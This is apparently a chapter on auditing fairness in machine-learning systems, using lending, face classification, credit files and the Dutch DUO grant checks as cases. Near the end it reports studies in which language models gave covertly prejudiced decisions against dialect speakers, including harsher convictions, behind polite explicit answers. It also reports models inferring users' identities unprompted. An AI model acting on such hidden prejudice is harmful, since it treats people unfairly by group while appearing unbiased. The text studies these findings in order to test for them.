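
A group's scarcity in the original data did not reliably predict whether more examples would help. Patients with medical support devices made up less than a fifth of the original chest X-rays, but training on more of their X-rays did not improve the model's performance for them. The best predictor was how differently the model represented the two groups. A model converts each case into a list of numbers before making its prediction, and if those numbers are similar for both groups, what it learns from one carries over to the other. The original training data included some members of every group, so the experiment measured only the value of extra examples, and a model trained on no examples from a group could do much worse for that group.

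### Three kinds of absence

Collecting more files helps when the lender has few from a group, such as its 10 seasonal workers. It helps much less when each file contains little information. If the lender has thousands of files on group B but each covers only one short-lived account, another thousand like them will leave it with the same problem. The lender needs to know more about each person, such as whether they pay their rent on time.

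Some people do not appear in the records at all. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of Street Bump, an app that detected potholes using drivers' smartphones. The app received fewer reports from neighbourhoods where fewer people owned smartphones, so a city that relied on it could conclude that the roads there were in good condition.

### Counting who is there

An auditor with access to the training data can count its members as follows:

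1. Define the population that the system will serve. For a lender, this is everyone who applies, including people it refuses.
2. Compare each group's share of that population with its share of the training data. If the invented lender trains its next model on the people its current model approved, group B will supply 1,200 of 8,000 files, or 15 per cent, although it makes up 20 per cent of applicants.
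3. Count the outcomes in each group. Those 1,200 files include only 80 defaults, so the model has to learn what default looks like in group B from 80 cases.
4. Count combined groups. If women under 30 make up a tenth of group B's borrowers, the files contain 120 of them, of whom perhaps eight defaulted.

Checking who is missing from the training data is the easiest test for any of the four sources of unfairness. An auditor can compare the groups' shares of the data without having the model or knowing who repaid. A reliable description of the data may be enough, and developers can run the test before they build anything.

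Counting each group's files is a poor guide to harm, because it does not show whether the groups need different rules or how much information the files contain about each person. Matching the population's shares is not always the right aim either. Each extra file on a group improves the model less than the one before, so the lender may gain more from another file on group B than from another on group A. Rolf and colleagues showed that if examples are equally informative in every group, the mix that minimises average error contains a larger share of the minority than the population does. For example, if each group's error were inversely proportional to its number of files, the best training set for the lender would draw a third of its files from group B.

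### Learning curves

A *learning curve* shows how a model's error changes as its training data grow, which is better evidence of whether a group needs more examples. To draw one for each group, an auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Set aside test cases with known outcomes, including enough from each group, and never train on them.
2. Train the model on a small random sample of the remaining files and measure each group's error on the test cases. Repeat this with many different samples of the same size and take the average.
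3. Do the same with larger and larger samples.
4. Fit a curve to the results.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, use the curve

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where *n* is the number of training examples, α and β describe how the error falls, and δ is the level it approaches as the data grow without limit.

Suppose the lender's model misclassifies 40 per cent of group B when it trains on 100 of the group's files, 32 per cent with 400 and 28 per cent with 1,600. The error falls by 8 points and then by 4, so further fourfold increases should reduce it by 2 points, then 1, and so on towards 24 per cent. Group A's error has levelled off at 13 per cent. More files from group B could therefore close about 4 points of the current 15-point gap.

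The estimated limit is much less certain than the measurements. If the last error had been 29 per cent instead of 28, the same calculation would put the limit at about 27 per cent. The forecast also depends on new files describing the same kinds of people as the old ones. If the recorded outcomes are wrong, the curve measures only how well the model learns those errors.

The curve for group B can fall because the model has seen more of group B or simply because it has seen more people. Rolf and colleagues separate these effects with the formula

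error in group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

where *n_g* is the number of examples from the group, *n* is the number from everyone, and the other terms are constants to estimate. An auditor can distinguish the two by changing group B's share while keeping the total number of files fixed. If group B's error barely moves, files from anyone would help it just as much.

Developers who cannot collect more data often give a scarce group's files extra weight in training. This can change which rule the algorithm chooses, but it adds no information. If the lender counts each of its 10 seasonal workers four times, their recorded default rate stays the same. Rolf and colleagues found that re-weighting could help, but that the dataset's make-up affected accuracy more consistently.

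### Splitting an error gap into three parts

Chen and colleagues divide the gap between two groups' errors into parts with different remedies. The lender could train its model many times, each time on a different random set of files of the same size.

| Part | What it is | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | The models disagree because each saw different files | More examples |
| Bias | Even the models' typical prediction is not the best possible one | A more suitable type of model |
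| Noise | People with identical inputs have different outcomes | New inputs |

("Bias" here means a poor fit between the model and the data, with no suggestion of prejudice.) The gap between the groups is then

gap = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance

For example, suppose 20 per cent of applicants with the same inputs default, and the models give them an average score of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Noise contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the average squared error, bias contributes (0.30 − 0.20)² = 0.01 and variance contributes 0.10² = 0.01. The total is 0.18, and adding more files to the training data could remove only the 0.01 that comes from variance.

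If noise is higher for one group, no model can give both groups equal errors unless someone adds new information or makes the predictions worse than they could be. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend looking for better data before constraining a model to treat groups equally.

An auditor can estimate variance by retraining the model on different samples. Separating bias from noise is much harder, because nobody knows what the best possible prediction would be. But noise is the same for two models that use the same inputs, so the auditor can test whether a different type of model helps. More files could remove 4 points of the lender's 15-point gap. If a more flexible model removed another 3, the remaining 8 could be noise, or bias that a better model would remove.

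Chen and colleagues applied these ideas to three datasets. In US census data, their model for predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. This gap shrank by 40 per cent as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but the trend suggested that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. The gap was widest among managers, where the model missed 41 per cent of high-earning women and 16 per cent of high-earning men, so more detailed job categories might help. In a second dataset, of book reviews, the gap between male and female authors might have disappeared with more examples of the less represented sex.

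In the third test, a model predicted deaths among 25,879 hospital patients from their clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4 per cent of the data and White patients made up 71 per cent. An auditor who looked only at the counts would have wrongly expected the model to be less accurate for Hispanic patients.

### What Gender Shades found

The best-known study of missing faces is *Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018). They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++, that guessed whether a face was male or female. (This is a different task from matching a face to a database, as the software in the British police test does.)

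Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark designed to be geographically diverse, they made up 4.4 per cent of the people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified their skin on a six-point scale, because a dataset can include many Black people and still contain few with very dark skin.

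| Share misclassified, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Poor photographs do not explain the differences. The South African pictures were consistent in quality and included people with both lighter and darker skin, yet Microsoft's program misclassified 24 per cent of the darker-skinned women in them and nobody else.

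None of the companies disclosed their training data, so the study could not show that unbalanced data caused the errors, although it is often taken as proof of this. The lack of dark-skinned women in public test sets shows how developers could have overlooked the problem, but not what data the programs were trained on. A simple shortage of dark-skinned faces also doesn't explain the Face++ results, because the program did very well on dark-skinned men. One possible explanation is that it tended to answer "male" when it was unsure.

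All three companies released new versions within seven months. In an August 2018 retest on the same photographs, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups had fallen from 21 to 2 percentage points for Microsoft, from 34 to 4 for Face++ and from 34 to 17 for IBM. Rolf and colleagues attribute the improvements to extra data the companies collected for the groups concerned. This is plausible, but the companies did not publish enough detail to rule out other changes.

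Good results on one set of photographs may not carry over to another. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024) tested the Microsoft, Face++ and Amazon programs on pictures of 6,579 professional cricketers. Face++ correctly classified 90 per cent of women from Australia, England, New Zealand and South Africa, but only 61 per cent of women from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies. For Microsoft, the figures were 96 and 88 per cent. Both programs correctly classified about 99 per cent of men from each group of countries.

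Jaiswal and colleagues also retrained DeepFace, an open-source program, on just 16 pictures, one man and one woman from each country. Its accuracy for women from the second set of countries rose from 30 to 89 per cent, while its accuracy for men from those countries fell from 100 to 91 per cent. Sixteen pictures can hardly have taught the program much about how women's faces vary. The retraining probably reduced its tendency to label faces "male", so the original problem was at least partly that tendency rather than a lack of examples.

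### Thin credit files

A *thin file* is a credit record with few accounts or a short history. One credit card held for a year puts 12 monthly payments on file, while five accounts held for ten years put 600. A single missed payment is 8 per cent of the first record and less than 0.2 per cent of the second. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that one old missed payment can therefore do outsized damage to a person with a thin file, even if it is a poor predictor of future payments.

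*How Costly is Noise?* measured how much less informative credit scores are for some groups, using US credit records from 2009 to 2017. Its main measure was the *AUC*, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays as safer than a randomly chosen person who defaults. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect score has 1. The AUC was 7 per cent lower for mortgage applicants from ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9 per cent lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. Because a coin toss already has an AUC of 0.5, a fall from 0.77 to 0.72, for example, removes nearly a fifth of a score's advantage over a coin toss. The researchers included refused applicants by checking whether they later defaulted on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, but had to estimate ethnicity from names and addresses.

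Scores predicted much better for people with more accounts, with an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

The researchers tested whether a shortage of minority applicants in the training data caused the gap by training their own models on 364,979 people, 23 per cent of them from a minority. They weighted the groups equally in training, then tried a separate model for each group. Neither change made much difference to the gap, and the separate models relied on similar information. This suggests that the same rules predict default in both groups, but that minority applicants' files contain less of the information those rules use.

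Differences in the files, such as the number of accounts, past defaults and types of loan, explained about half of the gap. The rest was mostly among people who had never defaulted. The researchers suspected that some of them had borrowed from payday lenders, which often don't report to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday loan records did not narrow the gap. Another possibility is that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict.

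Most of this gap appears to be what Chen and colleagues call noise, so a lender needs better information about each applicant rather than more applicants. Using an economic model, the researchers estimate that making scores equally precise could halve the gap in mortgage approval rates. This estimate depends on assumptions about how risk varies within each group, so it is less certain than the retraining results. Thin files can also persist because people whom lenders refuse cannot build a record of repaying loans.

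### People who are in no record

Suppose either 1,000 or 10,000 people in group B want a loan but have never applied, because the lender has no branch near them. The lender's files would be identical in both cases, so no analysis of them could reveal how many people are missing. An auditor needs a count of these people that does not depend on the lender.

The CFPB estimates how many adults have no credit record by subtracting the number of people with credit records from the number of adults in census data. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) gives its latest estimate. In December 2020, 2.7 per cent of US adults, or about 7 million people, had no credit record. Another 9.8 per cent had a record too old or too thin to produce a score.

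The bureau had estimated that 11.0 per cent of adults had no credit record in 2010, a figure that was widely cited. It later discovered that its data had left out anyone whose record contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, and it corrected the figure to 5.8 per cent. The correction reclassified several million people from having no file to having a thin one, but most of them still had no score, so the total share of adults without a score fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 per cent.

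Such estimates are sensitive to small errors because they subtract one large number from another. About 251 million adults had a credit record in 2020. If 1 per cent of those records were duplicates the bureau had missed, another 2.5 million people would have no record, which would raise the estimate by more than a third. The estimate also leaves out anyone missing from both the census and the credit records.

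Subtraction also shows only how many people are missing, not who they are or whether they would repay a loan. Kambara and Luce left a breakdown by group for later work. A city that suspects gaps in its pothole reports can send inspectors to randomly chosen streets, whether or not anyone there owns a smartphone. A lender can't do the same, because someone who has never borrowed has no repayments to inspect. The lender can look at rent or bank records, if the person has them, or make some loans and wait to see who repays.

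## Testing whether a system infers sensitive attributes from other data

Deleting the column that records group membership achieves little if the remaining inputs act as proxies for it. An auditor who suspects that they do needs to test separately whether the inputs reveal the attribute, whether the model uses that information, and whether that use harms anyone. Separate tests are needed because the model may not use the information, and if it does, the use may not harm anyone.

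### How weak clues add up

Suppose the invented lender's files contain 25 yes-or-no facts about each applicant's shopping, phone and browsing habits. Each fact is true of 60 per cent of people in group B and 40 per cent in group A. One fact alone is nearly useless for inferring an applicant's group. Group B makes up a fifth of applicants, so the odds that an applicant belongs to it start at 1 to 4, or 0.25. Learning that one fact is true of the applicant multiplies those odds by 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 20 to only 27 per cent.

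Each fact that is false of an applicant multiplies the odds by 40 ÷ 60, which cancels out one true fact. If 18 facts are true of an applicant and 7 are false, 11 true ones remain. The odds are then 0.25 × 1.5¹¹, or about 22 to 1, so the probability that the applicant belongs to group B is 96 per cent. Most people are harder to place. With 15 true facts, the average for group B, the probability is 65 per cent. With 10, the average for group A, it is 3 per cent.

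This calculation assumes that the facts are unrelated within each group. In practice, they overlap. Someone who lives in a district also tends to use its shops, so knowing where they shop adds little to knowing where they live.

### Whether the inputs reveal the attribute

The usual test is to train another model, here called the *attribute model*, to predict group membership from the lender's inputs:

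1. Collect the inputs and the group membership of a sample of applicants.
2. Train the attribute model on part of the sample.
3. Use it to give each remaining person a probability of belonging to group B.
4. Calculate the AUC, which here is the chance that a random member of group B gets a higher probability than a random member of group A.

For example, suppose three members of group B get probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two members of group A get 0.5 and 0.2. The member of group B has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs with one person from each group, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 would be chance, and 1 would be perfect. With 200 people from group B and 800 from group A, an AUC of about 0.8 has a margin of error of roughly 0.04.

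The table shows the AUC for clues like the lender's when the attribute model counts how many are true. In the last column, any two clues have a correlation of 0.1 within each group.

| Number of clues | AUC, unrelated clues | AUC, slightly overlapping clues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 100 | Over 0.99 | 0.81 |

Even a small overlap makes a large difference, so the number of inputs is a poor guide to how much they reveal.

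A low AUC is weak reassurance. A more flexible attribute model might have found a pattern that this one missed. The AUC is also an average, so it can be low even when a few people's group can be inferred with certainty. If a tenth of group B uses a shop that nobody in group A visits, and nothing else distinguishes the groups, the AUC is 0.55, but the lender's model could identify every one of those customers as a member of group B.

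A high AUC can also be misleading. If the auditor estimated group membership from surnames and addresses, and address is one of the lender's inputs, the attribute model may do well just by reconstructing the auditor's estimate.

### Whether the model uses what the inputs reveal

The flip test can't answer this, because there is no group column to change. An auditor can instead add the column, retrain the lender's model and see which inputs lose weight. In a simple model with one yes-or-no input, the weight that the input gets when group membership is missing is

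b + c × d

where *b* is the input's effect on default among people of the same group, *c* is the difference in default between groups among people with the same input, and *d* is the difference in group B's share between people who have the input and people who don't.

Suppose shopping at a discount store has no effect on default within either group, so *b* is zero. Group B defaults 10 percentage points more often and makes up 50 per cent of the store's customers but only 10 per cent of other applicants. The model will add 0.10 × 0.40, or 4 percentage points, to the estimated risk of everyone who shops there, solely because shopping there is a clue to group membership. A late payment that raises the risk by 8 points within each group would still add 8 points after the auditor added the group-membership column.

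For a lending model with many inputs, an auditor can retrain the model with the sensitive attribute included, then score every applicant using the same value for that attribute. The new scores still use the other inputs to predict default within each group, but no longer use them to infer group membership. If the gap in refusal rates between groups narrowed from 25 to 20 percentage points, about a fifth of the original gap came from the model using inputs as stand-ins for group membership.

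A cruder method removes all average differences between the groups before retraining. If group A's members have been customers for 8 years on average and group B's for 2, the auditor replaces each person's years with the difference from their group's average. Because this also removes differences that are relevant to repayment, it gives an upper estimate of how much of the gap comes from inputs correlated with the attribute, not a measure of inference.

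Both methods need the training data, group membership and accurate outcome records. If the lender's staff record defaults more readily for group B, *c* will include that target bias, and the auditor will mistake it for a real difference in risk.

### Whether the use causes harm

To test for harm, an auditor compares people from different groups who have the same true risk. Nobody observes true risk, so the auditor needs a better estimate than the lender's, perhaps from rent and bank records for a sample of applicants. Suppose that among people with an estimated risk of 10 per cent, the lender refuses 6 per cent of group A and 22 per cent of group B. If group B's refusal rate falls to 11 per cent once the auditor removes the effect of data that stand in for group membership, the inference was causing the lender to refuse many safe applicants.

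The same test can also flag data that helps a model judge people correctly. In the earlier example of income swings, the model needed an applicant's type of work to assess seasonal workers correctly. Type of work would also be a good predictor of membership in group B. A lender that deleted it to prevent inference would again refuse seasonal workers because of income swings that don't indicate credit risk in their case.

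### When a good predictor is also a proxy

Another hypothetical lender has the same numbers of applicants and defaults. Its model uses only one input, whether the applicant has ever missed a payment, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 25 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| With a missed payment | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Default rate, with a missed payment | 30% | 30% |
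| Default rate, without one | 5% | 5% |
| Share refused | 20% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 53% |

Missed payments predict group membership with an AUC of 0.70. But the model doesn't use them as a proxy for group, because they predict default equally well within each group and adding the group column would change nothing. Applicants with the same estimated risk get the same decision, yet more than half of the people in group B who would have repaid are refused, compared with about a sixth in group A.

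The lender passes the tests for use of the sensitive attribute and for equal treatment at equal risk, but fails a comparison of error rates. Whether the system is unfair depends on why group B misses more payments, and on whether some other input would predict default as well with a smaller gap between the groups. Further analysis of these figures won't settle that question.

Similar questions arise under European law. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the EU's top court found that treating part-time workers differently in a pension scheme was indirect discrimination, because over 80 per cent of part-time workers in Spain were women. An organisation can defend such a rule by showing that the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Using missed payments might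 meet that standard, but using a proxy that predicts nothing clearly would not.

### Flexible models and inferred race in US mortgages

When a lender replaces a simple formula with machine learning, some groups may gain more than others. The new model might have inferred race, or it might just be better at fitting complicated relationships between ordinary inputs and default. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call these explanations *triangulation* and *flexibility*, and try to separate them using data on more than 9 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013.

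One study compared traditional and machine-learning models for predicting default, with and without race among the inputs. If a flexible model does better because it infers race, giving race to the traditional model should produce much of the same improvement. If race adds little to the traditional model, the flexible model's advantage must come mostly from its flexibility.

Flexibility was the main source of the unequal effects. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the new models. According to the researchers' summary on the economics site VoxEU, the inequality appeared in the interest rates offered to people who got a mortgage, but machine learning benefited disadvantaged groups in decisions about who got one.

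A ban on proxies would therefore have done little to reduce the higher rates. But this finding may not hold for lenders with richer data. The study used conventional mortgage information, such as credit scores and loan amounts, which contains far fewer clues to race than a shopping or browsing history does. It also covered only approved borrowers, in a period when US lenders were unusually strict, so it provides less evidence about the people whom lenders turned away. The estimates of interest rates and approvals come from an economic model of how lenders compete, rather than from lenders that had switched.

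### The Dutch student-grant checks

A system can disadvantage a group through proxies without using machine learning. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, looked for students who claimed the grant for living away from home while living with their parents. It gave every recipient a risk score between 0 and 180, based on hand-written rules about three facts. Staff then went through the list of recipients and chose whom to investigate with a home visit.

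The three facts did not include ethnicity, but the counts for 2014 in Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) show that all three were related to it. In these counts, a student has a non-European background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

| Fact | Who got a higher score | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Type of education | Vocational students | 63% at the lowest vocational levels, 13% at university |
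| Distance from parents | Students living close by | Over 40% within a kilometre, 11% beyond 50 kilometres |
| Age | Younger students | 43% at ages 25 to 50, much lower at younger ages |

Age partly offset the other two, because it lowered the scores of older students, who more often had a non-European background. Combining two facts often made a student's background easier to infer. Only 11 per cent of university students aged 19 or 20 had a non-European background, compared with 66 per cent of students aged 23 or 24 at the lowest vocational levels. But facts can overlap here too. At those levels, distance from parents added almost nothing, since the share was 58 per cent for students living within a kilometre of their parents and 54 per cent for those living over 50 kilometres away.

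Students with a non-European background made up 22 per cent of grant recipients in 2014. They were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk and 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check. Most of the disparity therefore arose after the software had rated the students. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and suggests that the cause may be working instructions, such as one that exempted student houses from visits.

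An audit of the 2019 risk scores alone could have missed the disparity in who was selected. That year, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than Dutch students to be rated high risk. Many were refugees or other migrants whose parents' address DUO didn't know, and the software put such students in a separate "unknown" category. Students with a non-European background were still 3.6 times as likely as Dutch students to be selected.

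Visits that found no misuse are one measure of harm to people who had done nothing wrong. Students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as Dutch students to get such a visit in 2014 (about 1.3 per cent against 0.4 per cent). But Algorithm Audit's figures imply that about 60 per cent of visits to students with a non-European background found misuse, compared with 17 per cent of visits to everyone else. Someone could therefore argue that DUO should have visited students with a non-European background even more.

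That argument assumes DUO's findings were correct. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023) reports that the agency was losing one in four court cases over alleged misuse and sometimes relied on questionable neighbourhood surveys. DUO had visited some students at random, which would have allowed a fair comparison, but it visited too few for Algorithm Audit to tell whether misuse was really more common in one group.

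The random visits were enough to test how well the three facts predicted misuse. Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a letter from the education minister to parliament, reports that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only in certain ranges and only for students in higher education. DUO is therefore an easier case than the lender that relied on missed payments, because two of its three facts were proxies but not good predictors.

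The government apologised in March 2024. In October, a court ruled in one student's case that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully because the selection had been discriminatory. The minister then decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand resulting from the selection process. This was expected to affect 10,000 students, and the government set aside €61 million. Ministerie van OCW acknowledges that some people who cheated deliberately will also get their money back. In November, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated EU data protection law, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*.

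DUO now picks students at random, which removes the proxies but loses any predictive value the distance rule had. Erasmus Magazine reports in *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* that a state commission has advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services altogether. Amnesty International calls for strict regulation in *Profiled Without Protection* (2024).

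### Inference from online behaviour

Online records can reveal sensitive attributes. In *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 US volunteers who shared their Facebook "likes", the pages they had publicly endorsed. Using only the likes, their models distinguished Black from white users with an AUC of 0.95, women from men with 0.93, and gay from straight men with 0.88. Few of the gay men had liked anything explicitly about being gay, so the models relied mostly on weaker clues, such as tastes in music and television.

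A classifier that predicts whether men are gay with an AUC of 0.88 can still be wrong about most of the men it flags, because AUC does not measure the share of guesses that are right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 men are gay and the threshold is set so that the classifier flags 40 of them. It would typically also flag about 190 of the 950 straight men, so about five in six flags would be wrong. A company or police force that acted on these flags would out some gay men and mislabel a larger number of straight men as gay.

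### What language models infer from text

Language models can draw similar conclusions from ordinary writing without special training. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 comments by 520 users of the discussion site Reddit and asked it to guess attributes such as location, income and sex. Its first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. In one example, a writer complained about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The researchers judged the answers against labels people had assigned after reading the same comments, so the result covers only attributes that a careful human reader could infer. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models can probably do at least as well.

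A model that can guess an attribute when asked doesn't necessarily infer it unprompted. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested for unprompted inference in *Reading Between the Prompts*, using invented conversations that contained stereotypical hints about the user. They trained simple models to predict user attributes from the language models' internal activity, and also asked the language models questions designed to reveal those inferences. The language models did infer user attributes from the hints. For some groups, the inference persisted even after the user had stated a different identity. Adjusting the internal activity to match the stated identity largely corrected this, which is good evidence that the inference was affecting the answers.

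Dialect is a particularly strong clue to race. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the writers, without mentioning race. In a hypothetical trial where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 69 per cent of the time and speakers of standard English 62 per cent. When the crime was murder, they chose the death penalty for speakers of African American English in 28 per cent of cases and for speakers of standard English in 23 per cent.

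When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the same models gave much more favourable descriptions. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more polite, had improved these answers without removing the hidden prejudice. An auditor who tested only with explicit racial labels would have missed that prejudice.

It is less clear that the models infer race. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found negative associations with speakers of regional German dialects in every model they tested, and the models' decisions reflected them. Speaking Bavarian is weak evidence of a person's race, so part of the American result may come from a more general prejudice against non-standard speech. The effect of labels also differed, since describing someone as a dialect speaker increased the bias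 more than writing in the dialect did. An auditor should therefore test both explicit labels and indirect clues such as dialect, because results for one do not predict results for the other.

For a lender, the practical risk is that the system infers a sensitive attribute from free text, such as an applicant's explanation of a missed payment. An auditor could test for this by rewriting 500 explanations in another dialect, keeping the facts the same, and comparing the decisions. The test's main weakness is that changing the dialect can also alter the tone or make a text harder to follow, so speakers of the dialect should check that the two versions mean the same thing.

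### Why outsiders can rarely prove inference

An outsider usually sees only a system's decisions. A gap between groups in those decisions could arise because the system infers the sensitive attribute, because legitimate predictors differ between groups, or because the records are skewed. The first evidence against DUO was a gap of this kind. In a 2023 survey of lawyers reported by Erasmus Magazine, 367 of 376 students in court cases over the grant had a migrant background. The survey covered only students whom DUO had accused, who had gone to court, and whose lawyers responded, and it could not show which step of the process had singled them out.

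Early official figures also had to rely on surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). With better data, the disparity looked larger than the government had believed.

A company's own records may not contain proof. A model that treats certain shopping habits as a sign of group membership stores this association in thousands of numerical weights, and may have learned it without anyone intending it to. This makes claims about proxies hard to bring under the revised Regulation B, because they depend on the lender's intent.

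All three tests need data on group membership, which privacy law makes difficult to hold. The EU's data protection law restricts the collection of special categories of data, such as ethnicity. The AI Act's exception for detecting bias may help, but Holstege and colleagues note that it is still legally uncertain how the two laws fit together. DUO could use three proxies for ethnicity for 11 years without holding the data that would have revealed the problem.

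Holstege and colleagues tried to find the disparity without such data. Their software repeatedly splits people into clusters with similar inputs to find clusters with unusual results. It divided 214,599 students into three clusters. One consisted mostly of vocational students living near their parents. DUO's rules had rated 50 per cent of the students in that cluster as high risk, compared with 3 and 19 per cent in the others. National statistics later suggested that 41 per cent of the students in that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10 and 17 per cent in the others.

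The method can help an auditor decide where to look, but this was an easy test. The clusters used the same three facts as the score, so they were bound to recover much of what was already explicit in the rules. Without the national statistics, nobody could have told from the clusters that ethnicity was involved.

Statistics Netherlands, the trusted third party here, returned only counts, rounded to the nearest ten, with no results for groups of fewer than ten people. Those counts were enough to test a score built from three facts. But if a lender used hundreds of inputs, almost nobody would share the same combination of values, so counts would reveal little about which inputs act together as a proxy. An auditor would have to train the attribute model inside the statistics office's secure system and take out only the results.

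## Telling the sources apart when several act at once

An auditor usually finds a disparity before knowing its cause. Suppose the invented lender launches a credit card, and 8,000 people from group A and 2,000 from group B apply. The lender approves 70 per cent of applicants from group A and 55 per cent from group B. The 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 2 points, so chance doesn't explain it, but several of the sources could.

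### The order of the tests

The auditor should first find out at which stage the gap arises. According to the lender's logs, the model recommended approval for 71 per cent of group A and 58 per cent of group B. Staff who overruled the model therefore caused 2 points of the 15-point gap, and tests of the model can explain only the other 13.

Reviewers check the recorded outcomes next, because most of the later tests rely on them. They re-examine 200 recorded defaults from each group and find that 4 in group A and 50 in group B were only late payments. The lender corrects all its records and retrains the model, and the gap falls from 13 points to 8. If the reviewers had found equally few mistakes in both groups, they could have ruled out uneven record-keeping, but not unfair treatment that caused real defaults, such as charging group B more interest.

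With correct records, the auditor can check whether the groups differ in risk. The default rate here includes a random sample of refused applicants whom the lender approved as an experiment. It is 10 per cent in each group, so different base rates can't explain the remaining 8 points.

The auditor then tests the inputs. The lender still estimates annual income from a single month's earnings, and the estimate is often wrong for the seasonal workers in group B. Using twelve months of earnings cuts the gap to 3 points. Training on another 2,000 files from group B cuts it to 2, but the gap varies by about a point between retrainings, so the drop is little evidence of underrepresentation.

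The auditor tests for inference last, by retraining the model with the group column and then giving everyone the same value in it. This makes no difference with the corrected records, but it would have narrowed the gap by 4 points with the original ones. An auditor who had run this test first would therefore have blamed proxies for a problem that began with the lender's record-keeping.

| Source | Result that points to it | What else could produce that result |
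|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory or inaccurate input | Correcting or removing the input narrows the gap at little cost in accuracy | The input was a proxy, and the model used it to reproduce target bias |
| Target bias | Reviewers find more wrong outcomes in one group | The reviewers knew the group, or judged its cases differently |
| Underrepresentation | A group's errors fall as its share of a fixed number of files rises | The new files contain more information than the old ones |
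| Inference of group membership | Scores change when the model no longer needs other inputs to reveal the group | Target bias gave the model a reason to infer the group |
| Different base rates alone | The gap in false positive rates is about as large as the base rates imply | Target bias raised one group's recorded base rate |

Unequal error rates have no row because everything in the table can produce them.

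### How target bias and proxies interact

Whether target bias shows up as a disparity depends on how well the inputs reveal group membership. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, explain why with a formula. If a model has learned the records perfectly, someone with inputs *x* gets the score

score = P(A | x) × (recorded rate in A) + P(B | x) × (recorded rate in B)

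where P(B | x) is the probability that a person with those inputs belongs to group B, and each recorded rate is for members of the group with those inputs.

Suppose that among applicants with a certain income and debt, 20 per cent of both group A and group B default, but the lender has recorded a rate of 30 per cent for group B. If other inputs reveal the group, the model scores members of A at 0.20 and members of B at 0.30, and the lender refuses only group B. If nothing reveals the group and a fifth of these applicants belong to B, everyone scores 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.22. An auditor would then find no gap between the groups, even though the records are just as wrong.

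Jones and his co-authors tested this on eleven combinations of medical images and protected attributes. They relabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered records and tested them on the original ones. Accuracy fell significantly only where the images revealed the group with an AUC above 0.9, as chest X-rays do for sex. It did not fall significantly for photographs of the retina, which reveal sex with an AUC of only 0.64.

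Models trained on the altered records also learned to encode group membership internally, while those trained on the original records showed no sign of using it. This supports testing the outcomes before attributing unfairness to proxies.

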